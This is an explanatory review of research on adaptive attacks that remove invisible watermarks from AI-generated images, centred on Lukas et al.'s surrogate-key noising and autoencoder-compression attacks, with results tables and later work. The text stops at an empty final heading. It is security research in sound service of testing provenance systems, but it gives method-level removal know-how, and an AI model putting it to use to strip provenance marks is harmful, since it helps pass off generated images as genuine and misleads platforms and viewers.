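# Adaptive attacks on image watermarks using surrogate keys (Lukas et al. 2024)

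## What is an image watermark, and what counts as removing one?

An image watermark is a signal in a picture that a viewer cannot see but a matching detector can read. In *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) tested whether a watermark survives an attacker who knows the watermarking method but not its secret key. Their attacks cut detection to 6.3% or less for all five methods they tried, with little measured loss of image quality.

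Providers, the organisations that run AI image generators, mark their output so that a platform or a newsroom can check where a picture came from. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had put its SynthID mark on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. How much people can conclude from a missing mark depends on how hard marks are to remove.

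Lukas et al. define a watermarking method as three procedures: key generation, embedding and verification. Key generation produces a secret key, which the provider needs to embed and read the watermark. Embedding takes the image generator, the key and a message, usually a string of bits, and returns a generator that puts the message in every image it produces. If the watermark is added after an image is generated, that step counts as part of the generator. Verification takes an image, the key and the expected message, extracts a message from the image, and returns a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a match at least this good. The watermark counts as present if the p-value is below 0.01.

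The verifier has only the image, without the prompt or a log of user requests. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) called this the no-box setting in *PTW*, and it is the realistic setting for a picture found on social media.

Robustness is the property that an attacker can remove the watermark only by substantially degrading the image. The quality clause matters a great deal, because anyone can defeat any watermark by painting the picture grey. In slides for the 2024 ICLR conference, Lukas, Diaa and colleagues wrote the attacker's success as a joint probability:

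Pr[Verify(x′, key, message) = 0 and Q(x, x′) = 1]

Here x is the marked image, x′ is the image after the attack, and Q is a check that the two still look alike. The definition doesn't specify how much damage counts as substantial, so any claim of removal needs to include a measurement of image quality.

Lukas and Kerschbaum had earlier framed the same idea as a game. The defender draws a random key and message and uses them to watermark an image generator. The attacker must then produce 50,000 images. For each one, a coin flip decides whether the verifier examines the attacker's image or an unmarked one, and every wrong verdict raises the evasion rate. The attacker's score is that rate minus a penalty for images that don't look like real ones. The game limits the attacker to far fewer than 50,000 real photographs, because otherwise the attacker could win by submitting them.

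### The five methods

Three of the five methods come with the public code for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The simplest is DWT, named after the discrete wavelet transform, which splits an image into bands of coarser and finer detail. According to *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong 2023), DWT converts blocks of selected bands into frequency coefficients with a second transform, shifts certain coefficients to encode the message bits, and then reverses the transforms to rebuild the image.

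DWT-SVD adds a singular value decomposition, which factorises a block of coefficients into components ranked by size. This extra step makes it slower. According to the library's documentation, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, DWT-SVD is three times slower than plain DWT and RivaGAN is ten times slower, and plain DWT is the default because it is fast enough to run as images are produced.

RivaGAN uses neural networks instead of a hand-designed method. Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Robust Invisible Video Watermarking with Attention* for film, where a studio might want to trace a leaked preview copy. An encoder network hides 32 or 64 bits, giving some bits more weight at each pixel depending on the image content there, and a decoder network reads them out. Training also uses two opposing networks, a critic that learns to detect the mark and an adversary that learns to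 remove it with pixel changes no larger than the encoder's own.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, designed WDM to build the watermark into the generator. An encoder stamps a bit string on every training image, and a generator trained from scratch on those images learns to reproduce the stamp. Doing this for Stable Diffusion could take 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, so Lukas and colleagues instead ran the encoder over finished images. Their WDM result therefore applies to the stamp and its decoder, and doesn't show how well a mark learned by the generator would hold up. Zhao and colleagues did not retrain large text-to-image models either. They proposed fine-tuning those models to produce a preset picture, such as a QR code, in response to a trigger prompt, which identifies the model but does not make its ordinary output traceable.

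All four of these, as tested, change an existing image, and researchers call such marks post-hoc. Tree-Ring adds its mark before generation starts. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from an array of random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture emerges. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, write a pattern of concentric rings into the Fourier transform of that starting noise (its description as a sum of waves) and then run the generator as usual. To read the mark, the provider runs the process backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings in its Fourier transform. They use rings because rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves a ring unchanged.

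A post-hoc mark is the difference between an original image and its stamped copy. A Tree-Ring image has no unmarked original, so a viewer has nothing to compare it with to notice the slight changes the mark makes to the layout of the scene. Tree-Ring is thus the more elegant idea, but *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) observes that the industry has mostly chosen post-hoc marks. Gowal and colleagues explain that Google did so because a post-hoc mark works on the output of any generator, present or future, and one detector can serve them all.

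### Deciding whether the mark is there

For the four methods with bit messages, verification comes down to counting. Take a 32-bit message, the length Lukas and colleagues used for DWT, DWT-SVD and RivaGAN. The detector reads 32 bits from the image and compares them with the provider's 32. An unmarked image should agree on about 16 of them, as 32 coin tosses would. The p-value for k matches is the chance of k or more heads:

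p = [C(32, k) + C(32, k+1) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³²

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to pick k positions out of 32. With 24 matches p is about 0.0035. With 23 it is about 0.01003, which misses the 0.01 limit by a hair, so the detector needs 24. For WDM, with its 40-bit messages, the same sum gives 28.

An attacker therefore only needs to make nine of the 32 bits wrong. Getting too many wrong can backfire, because an unmarked picture is as unlikely to disagree on 30 bits as to agree on 30. Jiang and colleagues proposed a double-tail detector that flags both cases. Against this detector, the attacker is safest with about 16 matching bits, as expected from an unmarked picture.

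The coin-toss model is only an approximation because, as Gowal and colleagues note, the bits that a decoder returns usually do not behave like fair coins. If the provider chooses its message at random, the formula is correct for a single unmarked image, averaged over all the messages the provider might have chosen. But a provider may pick one message and check millions of images against it. If the decoder tends to return similar bits for many unmarked images, a message that happens to resemble those bits will match far more of them than the formula predicts. Google's team avoids the coin-toss assumption by calibrating its detector on held-out marked and unmarked examples.

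Tree-Ring's test measures the squared distance between the pattern recovered from the image and the pattern the provider embedded, since Tree-Ring has no bits to count. The p-value is the probability that an unmarked image, whose recovered noise should be Gaussian, would give a distance at least that small.

Lukas and colleagues report TPR@1%FPR, as Wen and colleagues had done, to put such different tests on one scale. The evaluator sets the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked images (the false positive rate), then reports the share of marked images it catches (the true positive rate). Wen and colleagues used 1,000 unmarked images per run, so they set the threshold where the detector wrongly flagged ten. An attack that made marked images indistinguishable from unmarked ones would lower the true positive rate to about 1% rather than zero, because the detector would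 still flag them at the false positive rate.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for real use. A platform that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly label 10,000 of them as AI-made, and Gowal and colleagues want a far lower rate. But lowering the rate makes the watermark easier to remove, so scores measured at 1%, if anything, overstate how well it survives attack. At one false alarm in 10,000, a level Jiang and colleagues give as an example, a 32-bit message needs 27 matching bits under the coin-toss model, so six wrong bits are now enough to defeat it.

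### What the attacker has to work with

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Here, the attacker wants high-quality images from the provider's generator without the watermark. The attacker can buy a limited number of marked images through the provider's interface and can download photographs and captions freely. The attacker also has an open surrogate generator, which is weaker than the provider's; otherwise there would be no reason to use the provider's. The attacker cannot afford to train a new generator from scratch.

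The attacker knows the watermarking algorithm but has neither the key nor the message, and cannot submit images to the provider's detector. Lukas and colleagues call an attack designed for that algorithm under these conditions an adaptive attack. In their version, the attacker makes a surrogate key locally and uses it in place of the missing one.

Tests of new watermarks have often assumed a much less capable attacker. The attacker in Wen and colleagues' paper applies six common edits: JPEG compression, blur, added noise, cropping, rotation and brightness changes. Strong versions of these edits already make watermarks harder to detect. On Stable Diffusion images, TPR@1%FPR averaged over the unedited images and the six edits was 9.2% for DWT, 26.2% for DWT-SVD, 44.8% for RivaGAN and 69.4% for the ring version of Tree-Ring. DWT scored only 62.4% on unedited images, and that score accounts for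 nearly all of its average, so its watermark was almost never detected after an edit.

Still, these were rough edits, including a 75-degree rotation and brightness raised by up to a factor of six. A picture in that state is of little use to someone who wants to pass off a convincing fake, and it hardly counts as removal under the definition of robustness. The edits also don't make use of how the mark works. They damage the whole picture, which may also damage the message. Gowal and colleagues use "robustness" for everyday changes and "security" for deliberate attack, while Lukas and colleagues use "robustness" for both.

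Other attacks depend on the detector. In one setting that Jiang and colleagues studied, the attacker can send any image to the provider's checking service, which answers only whether it detects a watermark. The attack starts from a copy edited so heavily that the service no longer detects the watermark, then moves it step by step back towards the marked original, checking each time that the watermark remains undetected. This always evades detection, and more queries allow the final image to be closer to the original. A provider can respond by limiting queries or closing the service to the public. Neither measure affects the attack of Lukas and colleagues, which never contacts the detector and which an attacker can prepare before the provider starts using the watermark. Jiang and colleagues had also tried attacking through a decoder they trained themselves, with limited success.

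Security research has long assumed that the attacker knows the method. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. According to *Steganography Security* (2018), Furon and colleagues introduced the principle to data hiding in 2002. The practical reason for the assumption is that methods are hard to keep secret. Three of the five methods here are in a public software library, the other two appeared in research papers, and staff who know a method may change jobs. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) warns that a scheme that relies on a hidden embedding process becomes trivial to detect, forge or remove once someone discloses that process.

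Watermarks fit the principle less well than ciphers do. An attacker can break a watermark without recovering its exact secret, a difference central to the analysis in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026). The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that releasing the detector also gives away information that helps people remove or forge the mark. Gesny and Giboulot point out that many modern post-hoc systems have only a trained encoder and decoder, with no secret key, so under the principle they have nothing to keep secret. For RivaGAN and WDM, Lukas and colleagues treat the decoder's trained parameters as the key.

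Lukas and colleagues accept that secrecy stops adaptive attacks on a provider such as Midjourney, which does not disclose its generation algorithms, as long as nothing leaks. After a leak, a new watermarking method protects only new images, and the provider must still recognise the old mark in every image already in circulation. Google keeps SynthID proprietary, but its engineers still test it against attackers who know more than they expect real ones to know.

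## How can an attacker target a watermark without its secret key?

The attacker does not have the provider's key but does have the procedure for making keys. They can therefore set up a private copy of the system, mark some images with a key they generate themselves, and practise removing the mark. Lukas and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They define a score that rewards a successful attack, and a computer adjusts the attack to raise it. Earlier adaptive attacks had broken watermarks in image classifiers, but researchers had to design each one by hand.

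### The objective

In lightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the parameters θ that maximise

E [ Verify(A(x), key, message) + Q(A(x), x) ]

A is the attack, which takes an image and returns an altered one, and θ is the set of numbers in the attack that the computer can adjust. The image x comes from a generator marked with some key and message. Verify returns the p-value, which must be high for the attack to evade detection. Q measures how similar the image looks before and after the attack. E averages over every key and message the provider might have drawn, because an attack that worked against only one key would be of little use.

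This score is looser than the joint probability in the conference slides by Lukas and colleagues, because it is a sum, so an untouched image still gets full marks for similarity. This matters little in practice, because neither of the paper's two attacks maximises the sum as written. Adversarial noising sets a hard limit on the damage to the image, and adversarial compression lets the attacker choose how much weight to give evasion.

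To raise a score like this, a computer follows the score's gradient, which gives the change in the score for a tiny change in each adjustable number. The attacker faces two obstacles. First, they don't have the provider's generator, and if key generation depends on the generator, keys made with a different one may follow a different distribution. Second, the verifier may have no usable gradient. For example, if a decoder ends by rounding each reading to 0 or 1, nearly every tiny change to a pixel leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which changes would raise the score.

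The attacker doesn't have the provider's generator, so they make keys with an open surrogate generator instead. They also lack the gradient, so they make a surrogate key, a substitute through which a computer can calculate gradients. Because these surrogates are only approximations, an attack tuned on them may work less well on the provider's images, and the attacker cannot test this in advance.

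### Making a surrogate key

Of the watermarking methods, DWT and DWT-SVD require the attacker to build the most, because their hand-designed verifiers are not differentiable. The attacker draws a key and trains a neural network to decode messages hidden with it. In each round, the attacker picks a random message, generates an image that carries it, has the network predict the message from the image, and adjusts the network to reduce its errors. Lukas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. After enough rounds, the network can be used in place of the original decoder, and its parameters are the surrogate key.

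(The paper's main text calls these two methods "DCT and DCT-SVD" at this point, where it means DWT and DWT-SVD, as its appendix confirms. The slip may come from the software. ShieldMnt's *invisible-watermark*, the library that supplies both, names them dwtDct and dwtDctSvd, because each applies a discrete cosine transform after the wavelet transform.)

WDM and RivaGAN already use neural networks as decoders, so gradients are available. The attacker runs the method's own key generation by training a new encoder and decoder from scratch. The new decoder is the surrogate key. It has the same design as the provider's decoder but different parameters, because training starts from different random values.

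For Tree-Ring, the attacker doesn't need to train anything. They draw a new ring pattern and can calculate gradients through the reversed diffusion process. Wen and colleagues use "key" to mean the pattern itself, whose ring values they draw from a Gaussian distribution. Lukas and colleagues call the pattern the message, and use "key" only for the choice of which elements of the Fourier transform carry it. Those elements form a disc around the lowest frequencies, which is part of the published method.

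Lukas and colleagues found that a single surrogate key was enough, although the objective averages over many keys. For some methods, each additional key would require training another network.

### Adversarial noising

The first attack borrows from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, calculated changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer. The attacker takes one marked image x and looks for a change δ to its pixels that solves

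maximise ‖Extract(x + δ) − Extract(x)‖₁, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Extract is the message read with the surrogate key, and the double bars denote the sum of the differences between the two readings. The attacker starts with the unaltered marked image and records the message read from it with the surrogate key. The attacker then changes the pixels step by step to move the reading as far from that record as possible, cutting any change larger than ε back to ε after each step. With ε at 2/255, no colour value can change by more than two units on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

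The loss has no term for visual quality, so the attacker relies on the cap on each pixel's change to preserve it. The loss also doesn't include the provider's message. The attacker only pushes the surrogate's output away from its initial value and hopes that the provider's output changes too.

The solution δ is specific to one image, so the attacker must repeat the optimisation for each one. The attack can also overshoot, because the loss is largest when every bit has flipped, and a double-tail detector is built to catch that. At the paper's highest noise limit, 10/255, the ordinary test caught none of the DWT images, while the double-tail test caught 57.3%.

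### Adversarial compression

The second attack adjusts an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct an image, instead of adjusting the images themselves. Every Stable Diffusion generator includes a detachable autoencoder, so an attacker who has a surrogate generator already has one. Reconstruction always loses some of the image, and the attacker tunes the autoencoder so that the loss includes the watermark.

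In the preparation stage, the attacker generates marked images with the surrogate key and random messages, passes each image x through the autoencoder to get x′, and adjusts the autoencoder's parameters to minimise

LPIPS(x′, x) − α ‖m − m′‖₁

LPIPS measures the perceived difference between two images, and a lower value means they look more alike. The attacker knows the embedded message m because they chose it, and m′ is the message extracted with the surrogate key after reconstruction. The number α sets the weight given to damaging the message relative to preserving the image, so a larger α damages the message more but changes the image more visibly.

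The autoencoder can change individual pixels by any amount as long as LPIPS stays low, which gives this attack freedom that noising doesn't have. For example, a slightly different texture in a patch of grass can change many pixel values by a lot and still look like the same grass.

The attacker can reuse the tuned autoencoder because the images and messages varied during training. Parameters that worked on only one image would not have kept the loss low, so the tuned parameters had to work for images in general. The attack itself requires no further optimisation and no surrogate key. The attacker passes the provider's image through the autoencoder and keeps the output.

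### When does a surrogate key transfer?

The attacker trains both attacks against one key and then uses them against another. An invented example, much simpler than any of the five methods, shows when this can work.

For example, a secret key might assign +1 or −1 to each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image. The detector multiplies each pixel by its key value and adds up the results to get a score. The provider marks the image by adding 2 to each pixel where the key is +1 and subtracting 2 where it is −1, which raises the score by 20,000. The attacker does the reverse with a surrogate key, subtracting 2 where that key is +1 and adding 2 where it is −1.

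| Surrogate key compared with the secret key | Change in the detector's score |
|---|---|
| Identical | −20,000 |
| Agrees on 90% of pixels | −16,000 |
| Unrelated | about 0, with a standard deviation of 200 |

If the surrogate key is identical to the secret key, the attack cancels the mark exactly. If the keys agree on 90% of pixels, 9,000 pixels each lower the score by 2 and 1,000 each raise it by 2, so the score falls by 16,000. If the keys are unrelated, about half the pixels change the score in each direction, so the changes nearly cancel and the mark stays almost intact, even though the image is damaged just as much.

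If the keys agree on a fraction a of the pixels, the score falls by 20,000 × (2a − 1). An attacker with a poor surrogate key can compensate by shifting the pixels further. At 75% agreement, a shift of 4 lowers the score as much as a shift of 2 with the true key. At 55%, the attacker needs a shift of 20, which starts to visibly damage the image. If the keys are unrelated, no reasonable shift is enough.

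A key that is only close to the secret one can sometimes work. *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (Bas and Furon, 2012) pointed out that, unlike in encryption, several different keys may give access to the same watermark. For example, one classical scheme hides a bit by rounding a value to one of two interleaved grids, and its secret key is the offset of the grids. Any guess within a quarter of a grid step of the true offset works, so a random guess succeeds half the time.

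The effective key length is −log₂ P, where P is the probability that an attacker's guess is close enough to work. For the grid scheme, it is one bit, no matter how many digits the provider used to record the offset. The system in BOWS-2, an international watermark-breaking contest, had an effective key length of 128 bits, the full length of the random seed used to generate its key, assuming the attacker guesses without any marked examples. In simulations of two related schemes, the effective key length fell steeply once the attacker had a handful of marked examples to learn from.

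### Does success with one key reveal a design flaw?

Lukas and colleagues argue that if key generation were random enough, nobody should be able to break robustness with a single surrogate key, even with access to the provider's own generator. Their attacks did succeed with a single one, so the key "seems to have little impact". This success is suspicious by Bas and Furon's measure, because if a key had even ten bits of effective length, a single blind guess would work only about once in a thousand tries. Lukas and colleagues drew three provider keys for each method, and their attacks cut average detection to a few per cent.

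The argument is strong for Tree-Ring because every key puts its rings in the same disc of low frequencies. An attacker who looks there can read the provider's actual pattern from a marked image, at least approximately, and push the image away from it, so the surrogate key doesn't need to resemble the secret pattern. Something similar probably holds for DWT and DWT-SVD. Lukas and colleagues ran both with the library's default parameters, and according to ShieldMnt, the DWT method writes each bit into the largest non-trivial coefficient of a block. This rule is public, so a decoder trained on one copy of the method will read the right places in images marked by another.

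The case is weaker for WDM and RivaGAN because adversarial noising could not remove either mark without adding visible noise. Lukas and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' keys being "sufficiently randomized". Yet adversarial compression removed both marks, also with one surrogate key. By the paper's argument that should have been impossible, so either these keys are less random than they seem or the argument is too strong.

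There are good reasons to think that claim is too strong. In the toy example, the attacker pushes against a particular key, as noising does. Suppose the attacker instead splits the 10,000 pixels into blocks of 100 and replaces every pixel with the average of its block. The +2s and −2s of the mark nearly cancel within each block, and the mark's contribution to the score drops from 20,000 to about 200 for a typical random key. This attack doesn't require a surrogate key. Such crude averaging would ruin the picture, but a tuned autoencoder may have a similar effect on the mark with much less visible damage, by replacing the fine detail that can carry a mark with other plausible detail.

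The double-tail results for DWT also support this. The attacker uses the same kind of surrogate decoder to guide both noising and compression. Noising at the highest limit flipped so many bits that the double-tail test detected more than half of the images, but after compression it detected only 0.5%. We would expect this if compression scrambles the message instead of inverting it, but it doesn't prove that compression works regardless of the key. Tuning the autoencoder against one watermarking method and trying it on another would test that directly. For text, *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* reports such a test: attacks trained against any one watermark also evaded watermarks they had not been trained on.

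For attacks that optimize an image against a surrogate key, later work suggests that one surrogate is often too few. In *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied learned watermarks whose architecture, message length and training data the attacker doesn't know. An earlier attack with a single surrogate model almost never succeeded against these watermarks. They searched for one change to the image that altered the output of many surrogate decoders at once, and with 100 decoders the change evaded detection in more than 85% of checks. Using many surrogates is closer to the original objective, which averages over keys, than anything Lukas and colleagues ran.

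In the toy example, combining many surrogate keys strengthens the attack. Suppose each of 101 surrogate keys agrees with the secret key on only 55% of pixels, with independent errors. One such key lowers the score by 2,000. A majority vote among all 101 agrees with the secret key on about 84% of pixels and lowers the score by nearly 14,000. But if the surrogates have nothing in common with the secret key, a vote among even a thousand of them does no better than random guessing. Hu and colleagues likewise base their theoretical bounds on how strongly the surrogate and target decoders correlate, and they say it is unclear whether their attack would work on an entirely new kind of watermark.

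A designer can try to build a watermark that fits the unrelated-key row of the table. For one diffusion watermark, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) shows that an attacker who knows the secret pattern only up to a random rotation can do no better than add white noise of the same strength. Gesny and Giboulot add a secret key to a neural post-hoc watermark by writing the message along secret directions in the decoder's output space.

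They also distinguish two problems that the "design flaw" argument conflates. The first is whether an attacker can work out the key from marked images, which a well-made key can prevent. The second is whether an attacker can alter an image so that the decoder network misreads it. They call this a "wholly different problem" that their secret key is not meant to solve.

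## What did the experiments show, and what have later tests added?

Lukas and colleagues simulated a provider running Stable Diffusion 2.0 and an attacker with only Stable Diffusion 1.1, an earlier and weaker release. They drew three secret keys for each watermarking method and averaged the results. They measured detection on 1,000 images and overall image quality on 5,000, using MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

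Lukas et al. counted an attack as successful only if it brought the watermark detector's true positive rate below 10% at a 1% false positive rate. When several attacks succeeded, they chose the one that changed the images least, as measured by LPIPS.

| Method | Best attack | LPIPS | Marked images still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Noising, limit 2/255 | 0.032 | 5.2% |
| WDM | Compression, one pass | 0.056 | 2.0% |
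| DWT | Compression, one pass | 0.077 | 0.8% |
| DWT-SVD | Compression, one pass | 0.075 | 1.9% |
| RivaGAN | Compression, one pass | 0.073 | 6.3% |

The detector's false-alarm rate is 1%, so it would flag about ten of 1,000 unmarked images, give or take three. DWT's 0.8% in the last column is therefore consistent with chance. RivaGAN's 6.3% is well above chance, so some of the mark survived, but a platform relying on it would still miss about 94 of every 100 attacked images.

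These small percentages are imprecise. In *SERUM*, Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026) criticise another paper for setting the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate with only 1,000 images, because ten false alarms then determine it. The true rate could plausibly lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. The same problem applies to an evaluation of this size, so the gap between 0.8% and 2.0% is hard to interpret. This imprecision doesn't undermine the main result. Under the weakest noise Lukas and colleagues tried, the detectors for WDM, DWT-SVD and RivaGAN still caught every marked image.

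Lukas and colleagues tried ordinary edits, including blur, JPEG compression, cropping, Gaussian noise, jitter, quantisation and rotation, and concluded that only adaptive attacks both evaded detection and preserved the image. This is consistent with the results of Wen and colleagues, whose edits nearly always destroyed the DWT mark but were harsh enough to ruin the picture.

One of the paper's ablations (tests that leave out part of an attack) shows an exception to that conclusion. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder removed the DWT mark without any tuning, so an attacker doesn't even need a surrogate key to defeat DWT. The untuned autoencoder failed against the other four methods, while the tuned one removed their marks in a single pass.

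### Noising and the double-tail detector

Noising worked very well against Tree-Ring but much less well against the other watermarks. The table shows the percentage of marked images detected, first by the ordinary test and then by the double-tail test. It leaves out Tree-Ring because Tree-Ring has no bits to count.

| Method | Noising, 2/255 | Noising, 6/255 | Noising, 10/255 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
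| WDM | 99.9 / 99.0 | 68.0 / 68.7 | 29.9 / 36.9 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| DWT | 79.1 / 75.0 | 50.2 / 49.5 | 0.0 / 57.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| DWT-SVD | 99.5 / 99.0 | 0.0 / 23.3 | 0.0 / 11.8 | 1.9 / 2.5 |
| RivaGAN | 99.9 / 99.9 | 96.3 / 96.6 | 67.0 / 63.3 | 6.3 / 5.7 |

For a 32-bit message, the double-tail test flags an image with 8 or fewer matching bits as well as one with 24 or more. Under the coin-toss model, it flags about 0.7% of unmarked images, which is still within the 1% limit. To evade detection, the attacker now needs between 9 and 23 matching bits, whereas any number up to 23 was enough before.

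Noising often overshoots this range. Against DWT-SVD, noising with a limit of 6/255 defeated the ordinary test completely but left 23.3% of images detectable by the double-tail test. Under that test, noising did not reduce detection below 10% for any of the four methods, even at the highest limit.

The second tail made almost no difference to the compression attack, which seems to scramble the message instead of inverting it. Lukas and colleagues conclude that a real attacker would always choose compression.

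### What the attacks cost

According to the abstract, optimising the attacks takes less than one GPU-hour. According to the appendix, making a surrogate key for WDM or RivaGAN takes about four GPU-hours on a single Nvidia A100. The figures are compatible if the abstract counts only the optimisation done after the attacker has a key. Tuning the autoencoder takes less than ten minutes, and noising takes less than a second per image.

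An attack on WDM or RivaGAN takes a little over four GPU-hours from scratch. The attacker does this work only once, so the higher figure doesn't change the practical conclusion.

### How far the results reach

The two generators are closely related. Lukas and colleagues chose them for having the largest reported quality difference among the available public checkpoints, and call for tests with other models. They also gave the attacker the public parameters that each method's designers recommend. A provider who changed those parameters and kept them secret might be harder to attack, but they did not test this.

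The evidence for "no visible degradation" is also limited. Lukas and colleagues relied on metrics and their own inspection of examples, without a panel of viewers. LPIPS is somewhat less informative for the compression attack, because the autoencoder was tuned to keep LPIPS low. They also report FID, which compares a collection of generated images with real photographs, and CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt. Neither changed noticeably after the attacks, even for noising against DWT, which by their own account required visible noise. These two measures can evidently miss damage that a person would see.

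Lukas and colleagues did not test any commercial watermarks. DWT, DWT-SVD and RivaGAN come with Stable Diffusion's public code, but they describe their targets as academic systems and say that attacking a real service would take substantial engineering. They kept their code private and offered to consider individual requests, which makes both misuse and independent checking harder.

### Later attacks on other watermarks

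An, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *WAVES*, with 26 attacks, three watermarks and three sets of images, at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The watermarks were Tree-Ring; Stable Signature, which is trained into the last stage of the image generator; and StegaStamp, which a neural network adds to existing images and which is designed to survive printing and photographing.

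Some of their attacks used a surrogate detector, a classifier trained to recognise marked images without any use of the watermarking algorithm. The attacker then alters an image until the classifier changes its mind, and hopes that the provider's detector does too. An and colleagues trained such classifiers in three ways:

| What the classifier learned to separate | Tree-Ring still detected | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
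|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and unmarked images from one generator | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Marked images and real photographs | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Images carrying two different users' marks | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

The figures are averages over several attack strengths. The first setting is unrealistic if the provider watermarks every image, since the attacker could not get unmarked images from its generator. In the second, the classifier probably learned to tell generated pictures from photographs, which doesn't help detect a watermark. The attack failed against Stable Signature and StegaStamp even when the classifier was highly accurate, probably because the classifier relied on different features from the real detector. An and colleagues note that knowing the watermarking algorithm could make such attacks stronger, and cite Lukas and colleagues as an example.

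Tree-Ring's weakness lies in its encoder, the network that compresses a picture before the detector reverses the diffusion process. When An and colleagues directly attacked the same public encoder the provider used, average detection fell to 44.8%. When they attacked four other encoders instead, it stayed between 88.8% and 95.3%. This matters for the 2024 result because generators in one family often share an encoder. The 2024 paper's noising attack might do worse against Tree-Ring if the provider's encoder were private.

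Hu and colleagues had more success with surrogate decoders than others had with surrogate classifiers. They trained the decoders on images from DALL-E 2 and attacked watermarks on images from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Using 100 decoders from a mix of two watermarking methods, they evaded a double-tail detector more than 77% of the time for each of five target methods. They avoided overshooting by stopping the optimisation early.

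Two of the five targets had mathematical certificates of robustness, but these only cover changes up to a certain size, and the attack made larger ones. Against one target with a 64-bit message, the largest change to a pixel averaged about 15% of the full range, or 38 units out of 255, while Lukas and colleagues had set a limit of 10. To support their claim of good image quality, Hu and colleagues report averages above 0.92 on SSIM, a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Their result is good evidence that surrogate decoders can transfer between methods, but weaker evidence that the attacked picture always looks untouched.

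A public contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference gave research teams 300 watermarked images in each of two tracks. Teams knew the watermarking methods in the first track but not in the second. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won both tracks, from a team that included Lukas. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the organisers' detectors still found the watermark in 3.7% of the team's images in the first track and 4.3% in the second. The teams could check their scores up to five times a day, whereas the attacker in the 2024 paper gets no such feedback.

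### Have newer watermarks faced an adapted attack?

All of the watermarks tested in these attacks date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since been designed to resist such attacks. The useful question about a new watermark is whether anyone has attacked it using knowledge of how it works.

Kociszewski and colleagues' SERUM watermark mixes a fixed secret noise pattern into the random noise a diffusion model starts from. A small neural network checks the encoded image for traces of the pattern, so the provider doesn't have to run the diffusion process backwards, as Tree-Ring requires. SERUM's TPR@1%FPR, averaged over unedited images and eight kinds of edit, was above 99.7% on each of three versions of Stable Diffusion.

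That number slightly overstates how well the method would work in practice. Kociszewski and colleagues calculated a separate detection threshold for each kind of edit, but a verifier looking at a picture from the internet doesn't know how it was edited. They had also trained the detector on these edits. When they left rotation out of the training, detection of rotated images dropped to 18.5%, so training the detector to withstand some edits doesn't guarantee that it will withstand others.

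Kociszewski and colleagues tested SERUM against seven removal attacks that its detector had not seen in training. Most of these rebuild the picture with a compression network or a diffusion model. SERUM kept an average detection rate of 90.9%, compared with 65.4% for the best rival and 1.2% for Stable Signature. Detection was lowest, at 58.2%, in the last frame of a short video that one model generated from the picture. The abstract's claim of robustness against "any" removal attack is therefore too strong even on the paper's own evidence. More importantly for the comparison with Lukas et al. (2024), all seven are general attacks. Kociszewski and colleagues report no attack with a surrogate key or a surrogate detector built for SERUM, so its high scores don't measure its robustness to an adaptive attacker.

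*MOLM* (Fares, Tastan and colleagues, 2025) includes an adapted attack. Its watermark adds small sets of extra weights to 14 blocks of the generator's decoder. Each block uses one of four sets, and the choice encodes two bits, giving a 28-bit message that the paper calls a key. The attacker has the provider's own extractor, the network that reads the message, and follows its gradients to change the image. Access to the extractor gives the attacker more than a surrogate key would, although the abstract calls the attack "black-box".

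An extractor trained on edited images still read at least 96% of the bits correctly after this attack. Without that training, accuracy fell to 60%, or about 17 of 28 bits, at the largest permitted change, which was too low to detect the watermark.

The 96% accuracy that remained after the attack with full access to the extractor most likely reflects a poorly optimised attack. The largest permitted change was a mean squared error of 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For many photographs, that is enough to replace the whole picture with its average colour, which can't carry a message, so the attack should have succeeded easily. FID rose only from 28.4 to 29.0 between the smallest and largest budgets, which suggests that the attack changed the images much less than it was allowed to. An ordinary compression network at its strongest setting did better, cutting accuracy to 61% with no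 knowledge of the watermark.

Fares and colleagues also retrained their whole system from a different random start and found that the original extractor could read messages in the new copy's images no better than chance. This is encouraging because it suggests that two copies of the method hide their messages differently. But a surrogate-key attack depends on whether a change that removes the mark for one copy also removes it for the other, which they did not test. MOLM has therefore been tested against an adapted attack, but the attack was unconvincing and differed from the one that Lukas and colleagues proposed.

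### What can a proof guarantee?

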